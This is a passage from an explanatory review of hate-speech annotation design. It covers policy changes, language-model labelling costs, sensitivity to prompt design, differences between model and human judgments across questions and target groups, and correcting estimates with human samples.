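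Cheap retraining doesn't fully replace stored answers. The platform still needs test labels under the new rules, and a small set of new training labels can't show exactly how many old comments would count as hateful under those rules. A platform that publishes yearly figures could use stored answers to recalculate earlier years under the new definition, if it had asked the necessary questions.

### Changing the policy without relabelling

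A classifier can also keep the dimensions separate after training. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *PAM*, built a filter for chatbot responses that gives a separate score for each rule in a policy. The operator sets each rule's weight and the thresholds. The operator can drop a rule by ignoring its score, but adding one requires new examples and more training. The same limit applies to stored answers.

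Another option is to give a language model the current policy and let it judge each post directly, so a policy change means editing the prompt. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tried this with the rules of the social network Bluesky, which are about 3,000 words long, while Meta's run to more than 26,000. On 1,000 random posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. The researchers judged that only 27 of these posts broke the rules, so the scores are rough, but the gap is large.

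A model given a new policy in its prompt may keep labelling much as it did before. Zhang and colleagues had four language models judge the same texts under the intention policy and under the demonstration policy. When the two policies required different labels for a conversation with a chatbot, the models got both labels right only 6% to 17% of the time. Some of these failures may be errors in the derived labels, since the intention labels matched the human majority only 84% of the time. But a platform that relies on the prompt should test it on comments whose labels change under the new policy, because a model that still applied the old policy would do well on all the others.

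## Using language models to answer the questions

Extra questions are expensive because people must be paid to answer them. A language model can answer ten questions about a comment for a fraction of a cent, so a dataset builder could in principle ask every question about every comment. Machine labels remove most of the cost, but they introduce their own errors, which the usual agreement figures can hide.

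### Human and machine labels for TikTok comments

Hakimi and colleagues asked whether a language model's labels could replace human labels for training a classifier, and whether active learning is still worthwhile when a model can cheaply label everything. One language model picked out 25,974 comments about immigration from 277,902 German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. GPT-5.2 then labelled all 25,974 for $28, or about $0.001 each, compared with $0.083 for a human label.

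The researchers used the labels to train four small language models as classifiers, repeating each training run ten times. The table gives macro-F1 scores on the human-labelled test comments.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2, one question | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.703 |
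| 3,800 GPT-5.2, two questions | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2, one question | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.742 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2, two questions | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

GPT-5.2's two-question labels were about as useful as the human ones when there were 3,800 of each. When GPT-5.2 supplied 24,774 labels, they were better for three of the four classifiers and cost $28, compared with $316 for the human labels. Active learning gave no reliable gain over picking comments at random, perhaps because the first model had already removed the irrelevant ones.

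At full scale, the one-question and two-question labels both beat the human labels on the same three classifiers, so Hakimi and colleagues overstate their case when they write that only the two-question prompt gives the machine labels their advantage. The prompt mattered more with 3,800 labels, where the one-question labels did worse than the human labels on all four classifiers.

The two prompts differed in wording as well as in the number of questions. The one-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, and only the two-question prompt asked for a short reason with each answer. The wording may help explain why GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant with one question and 34% with two. The 34% figure was within one percentage point of the human rate.

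The saving is somewhat smaller than the difference between the two prices. At about $0.05 for one person's answers about one comment, the 3,800 training labels cost about $190, not $316. More than half of the budget for human labels went to the test labels, which the researchers needed to check whether the machine labels were any good.

Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident in their mistakes. Those trained on the two-question GPT-5.2 labels assigned more than 90% confidence to 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of the errors.

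### What a tenth question adds to the bill

GPT-5.2 answered two questions about each comment. Another question of similar length would add only about $0.0005 per comment, or $5.40 for 10,000 comments, even if the whole $28 paid for the questions rather than for reading the comments. At the invented prices for human annotators used in the earlier estimates, each question after the first adds about $930 for 10,000 comments with four annotators each.

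Some models cost even less. For *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) paid $0.000025 per comment to have ten questions answered. The model, a commercial product that Yadav calls "System One" to keep it anonymous, returns probabilities instead of text. Its vendor charges only for input, at $0.042 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A tenth question of 30 tokens would add about one cent to the bill for 10,000 comments.

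These prices assume that the model gets all the questions in one call. Asking each question separately costs more because the model has to process the instructions every time, and the instructions are usually much longer than the comment. A typical prompt in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) had 517 tokens of instructions for a tweet of 19 tokens.

Caching can avoid much of that cost. The server stores its work on the part of the prompt that doesn't change and processes only the rest. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) used this method to ask 24 yes-or-no questions about the emotions and tone of Polish texts. The question came at the end of the prompt, after the instructions and the text, so the server could reuse its work on both. Asking the questions separately gave about the same accuracy as one call that returned all 24 answers.

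### The same tweets in twelve designs

Saving money is therefore a weak reason to ask a language model only one question. But a model's answers, like a person's, depend on how the builder asks the questions.

Reiter and colleagues tested this on the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had shown to people in five layouts. Seven models labelled each tweet for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers kept the definitions the same and varied three other things:

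- They asked about both labels in one call, with either offensive language or hate speech first, or used a separate call for each.
- They showed the model one tweet at a time or six together.
- They asked for the labels alone or for labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

This gives 12 designs. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each design, which produced 755,999 usable answers for each of the two labels.

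A model's labels hardly changed when it repeated the same design, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 between two different designs. Agreement with the human majority was only 0.54. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was inconsistent even when it repeated a design, but leaving it out raises the median between different designs only to 0.78.

The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Much of that range comes from the choice of model. Averaged over all designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

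An ordinary margin of error covers only chance in the selection of tweets. With 3,000 tweets, the 95% margin for hate speech is about 1.7 percentage points. When Reiter and colleagues added the variation between runs, designs and models, the margin grew to 17.7 points, which is as imprecise as a random sample of about 27 tweets. Labelling more tweets with the same model and design would not help.

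The researchers also compared how much machine and human labels varied across designs. The standard deviation of the hate speech share was 5.1 points across the six machine designs that did not ask for confidence and 2.7 points across the five human layouts, so machine labels varied 1.9 times as much. For offensive language, they varied 1.4 times as much.

This comparison is rough because the people never saw six tweets at once. Each human figure also averages the answers of about 180 people, whose individual reactions to a layout partly cancel out, while each machine figure comes from one model. Averaging several models might narrow the gap, but only if they react differently to a design.

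The variation would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample, since many of these tweets were borderline. It also isn't clear how much it would affect a trained classifier. Reiter and colleagues did not train one, and in the human experiment the classifiers differed less than the labels did.

### Asking two questions together or separately

Asking about both labels in one call, with offensive language first, raised the estimated share of hate speech by an average of 2.3 percentage points compared with separate calls. Asking about both in one call with hate speech first lowered it by an average of 0.7 points. The effects in some models were much larger. The table gives each model's estimated share of hate speech with separate calls and single tweets, then the change from each alternative, in percentage points.

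| Model | Separate calls | Together, offensive first | Together, hate speech first | Six tweets at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4% | −5.5 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | +1.4 | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.2% | +11.7 | +0.4 | +8.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 34.0% | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | −1.4 | −8.8 | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.5% | +4.9 | +0.1 | −4.2 |
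| Llama 4 | 34.9% | +7.5 | +3.8 | −0.8 |

A builder can't correct for this with a single adjustment, because the same change pushes different models in opposite directions. Nor can a builder predict the direction from experiments on people. Putting both labels on one screen lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, while asking models about both in one call, with offensive language first, raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. People may have skipped the second box to save effort, but models don't have that motive.

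Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores, which a builder could use to discard doubtful labels, can't replace a comparison of designs. Their figures partly support this. The scores change with the design, and the average confidence for offensive language fell by 6.6 points when the models received six tweets at once. Just asking for a score raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 points.

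However, a model's stated confidence was quite good at predicting whether it would give the same label under another design, differing from the actual rate of agreement by only 5 to 6 points on average. It was much worse at predicting agreement with a person, with average gaps of 16 points for hate speech and 22 for offensive language. A builder can use low confidence to find unstable labels, but high confidence is poor evidence that people would agree with the label.

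### Nine models answer the ten questions

With only two labels, it is hard to see where models and people judge differently. *Rating the Raters* compares models with people on all ten questions from Measuring Hate Speech. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the questions about 5,990 comments. The researchers fitted the many-facet Rasch model to the machine answers alone and compared the resulting scores with those from human answers.

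The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.916, so the models ordered the comments from least to most hateful much as people did. This agreement is useful to a platform that only needs a ranking.

The thresholds differed more. On the 70 reference comments, all nine models were less severe than the median human annotator, so they rated comments as hateful more readily. In a wider test of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, and so closer to people. The correlation between severity and a general capability index was 0.52.

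But how readily the models gave hateful answers, compared with people, depended on the question. After adjusting for each model's overall severity, the researchers found that every model was more likely than expected to say yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, it generally took a more extreme comment to get a hateful answer from a model than from a person.

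Two comments show how people's and models' answers differed. In one, the commenter swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people labelled it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. The other described violence against disabled people. Most people and most models labelled it a call for violence, but 75% of people also labelled it a call for mass killing, compared with one of the nine models.

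The researchers suggest that models take the questions about extreme content more literally and apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad use of the term.

The literal answers may be no worse. A platform with a separate rule against calls for genocide would probably not want to apply it to every violent comment, and human answers to the two questions were so closely correlated that they barely distinguished such calls from other violent comments. But a builder who mixes human and machine answers needs to know that they differ. Adjusting each model's overall severity can't remove the difference, because the models are more lenient than people on one question and more severe on another.

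### Agreement that hides problems

*Rating the Raters* also gives agreement figures for the 70 reference comments. The first two columns of the table below show Krippendorff's alpha, and the last shows the average kappa between a model and the median human answer.

| Question | Among people | Among models | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
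| Dehumanisation | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Models agreed with each other more on the direct question about hate speech than on eight of the other nine questions, but they agreed with people less on it than on any other question. The kappas aren't strictly comparable, because this question had three answer options and the others had five. Still, a builder who only checked whether several models agreed would think the direct question was one of the safest to automate.

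High agreement can also hide answer options that don't work. On a five-point scale, "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", which should require a more hateful one than "neither". In the Rasch model, the thresholds between neighbouring options should therefore rise in order. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds estimated from the language models' answers were out of order, which means at least one option was never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed well on violence, with an alpha of 0.76. Replacing the scale with a yes-or-no answer would probably lose little information for these questions.

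*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) describes a similar problem in Bengali. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled posts for topic, sentiment, hate and sarcasm, and their labels were distributed almost identically. All four relied heavily on fallback options, with about 52% of topics labelled "other" and 65% of posts "neutral". Because the models share this tendency, a majority vote among them would not correct it.

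### Question order and target group

The nine-model comparison also included a test with most of the questions in reverse order, so that genocide came first and sentiment near the end. Most models became more severe, meaning less likely to give the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of giving that answer fell by between about 24% and 46%. The extreme questions may have made the later ones seem mild, but the reversed prompt also left out an example of dehumanisation, which could account for part of the effect.

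Asking one question per call made less difference for most models, but MiniMax M2.5 gave hateful answers much more readily when asked the questions separately.

The models' thresholds also depended on which group a comment was about. All nine models were more likely to give answers indicating hate for comments about Muslims than the human scores would predict, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally more severe than expected, while the less capable ones were generally less severe. The difference was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group.

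The human scores reflect who took part in the original project, so they aren't a neutral standard. But the differences still matter for training, because a classifier trained on one model's labels can learn to apply a lower threshold to comments about one group than to comments about another.

### What the spread of ten answers can show

When people disagree about how to label a comment, their disagreement shows that the comment is contested. A dataset builder who replaces them with one model loses that information. Yadav tested whether the answers to several cheap questions could recover some of it.

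The study used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of people who called each comment toxic. System One answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. The first was whether the comment was toxic, and the next six covered types of toxicity that also appear in the dataset: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content. The last three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

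The obvious way to find contested comments is to look for those where the model puts the probability of toxicity near 50%. Yadav compared this with a measure based on the six types of toxicity. For each type, the calculation takes the probability p of a yes and finds its entropy:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The spread is the average entropy over the six questions. If a model gives 0.6 for insult, 0.5 for identity attack, 0.1 for obscenity and 0.02 for the other three, the spread is about 0.48. If it gives 0.98 for insult and 0.02 for everything else, the spread is 0.14, because the model is nearly certain of every answer.

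Yadav then checked how well each measure picked out the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most. The score is the AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a random comment from the most disputed quarter has a higher value than a random comment from the rest. The spread over the six types of toxicity scored 0.75. Closeness to 50% on the main question scored 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

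The score depended on which questions were used. The spread over sarcasm, coded language and personal targeting scored only 0.52, or about chance. Having only three questions doesn't explain the low score, because every possible set of three from the six types of toxicity did better, with an average of 0.72. A comment can be clearly sarcastic without people disagreeing about whether it is toxic, but they are more likely to disagree about one that is borderline as both an insult and an identity attack.

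The method didn't carry over to 7,599 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, where the spread over the six types of toxicity also scored 0.52. Yadav's explanation is that the questions suited toxicity but not hate speech. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it by asking questions designed for hate speech. It also didn't directly measure why people disagreed, so a builder can't tell in advance which questions will work.

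The benefit also depends on the model and the sample. On 435 comments that several systems scored, the spread raised System One's AUROC only from 0.56 to 0.61. For Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, the spread did worse than the toxicity score alone.

Even a good measure of disagreement doesn't show which automatic decisions do the most harm. Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 to a missed toxic comment, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a human review. If half of all people find a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing it brings no benefit. With these penalties, choosing comments for review by their spread was hardly better than choosing them at random. The spread is more useful for finding comments that should prompt a discussion of the rules.

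### A human sample for each dimension

Because the results are this uneven, a builder needs human answers to every question the model answers, at least for a sample of comments. Checking accuracy on the combined label isn't enough. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (Zhu and Gligorić, 2026) reports a test in which models labeled the sentiment of short clips from the television series *Friends*. The most accurate method led to the conclusion that main characters were less often negative than supporting ones, while the human labels showed the opposite.

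A random human sample can correct such estimates. For the share of comments with some feature, the simplest correction is:

corrected share = model's share among all comments + (human share − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model finds insults in 28% of 10,000 comments. In a random sample of 200, it finds them in 30% and people find them in 24%. The corrected share is 28 + (24 − 30) = 22%. If the model and the people gave different answers on 14% of the sample, the standard error is about 2.6 points. With the 200 human answers alone, it would be about 3.0. The machine labels add only a little precision here, and would add more if the model made fewer mistakes.

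Zhu and Gligorić found that about 100 human labels gave stable estimates of how common a category was, while estimates of how categories relate to other variables needed at least 200. Their tasks involved video, so hate speech may need more labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) applies a related correction to the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, using 300 human-labelled comments to compare platforms. It reports that a model's probabilities are more useful for this than its yes-or-no labels.

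The correction fixes the overall share but not the labels of individual comments, so it doesn't clean up training data. A builder should also choose the sample size in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) warns that ordinary margins of error generally stop being valid if researchers keep adding human labels until the result looks settled, and it offers a method that accounts for this.

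Rare features need a targeted sample instead of a random one. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) used GPT-5 to find likely examples and non-examples of six kinds of hostility. Two trained annotators then labelled 100 posts for each kind without seeing GPT-5's answers. A builder can use such a sample to measure how well a model recognises each kind, but can't use it to estimate how common each kind is without weighting the posts to account for their chance of selection.

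Hiding the model's answers from annotators makes labeling more expensive. When Langner and colleagues stopped showing annotators the model's labels, the work took about 50% longer and agreement fell slightly. The extra time is worth paying for in a test, because people who see a suggested answer may accept it to save effort, as Beck's experiment suggests. At the invented prices, having four people answer all ten questions about 200 comments would cost about $230.

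### Several designs and separate results

The human sample shows how well one design works, but the builder has to compare designs to see how much the results depend on the choice of design. Reiter and colleagues recommend trying at least two reasonable designs on the same comments, and more if the builder wants to publish an estimate of how common hate speech is. Labelling 3,000 tweets once more with GPT-5.4 costs only about $4, or about $1 with six tweets per call. The builder should repeat the comparison after changing models, because a design that raises one model's figures can lower another's.

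Using the same model and design throughout removes some of the problem if the aim is only to compare groups or years. This works only if the design affects every group equally, and the results on target groups are a reason to check whether it does.

The builder should then report the results for each question separately, because an average would hide the differences between them. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models answer five yes-or-no questions about nearly 100,000 posts on the 2024 US election, then compared the machine labels for a sample of 1,000 posts with human labels. Recall ranged from 0.68 for satire to 0.90 for speculation, so the machine labels missed about a third of the satire but only a tenth of the speculation.

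Separate results for each question also show where human work is still needed. If a model matches people on insult and violence but not on dehumanisation, the builder can keep the machine answers to the first two and pay people to answer the third. At the invented prices, with four annotators per comment, that would cost about $3,200 for 10,000 comments, compared with $11,600 for people to answer all ten questions.
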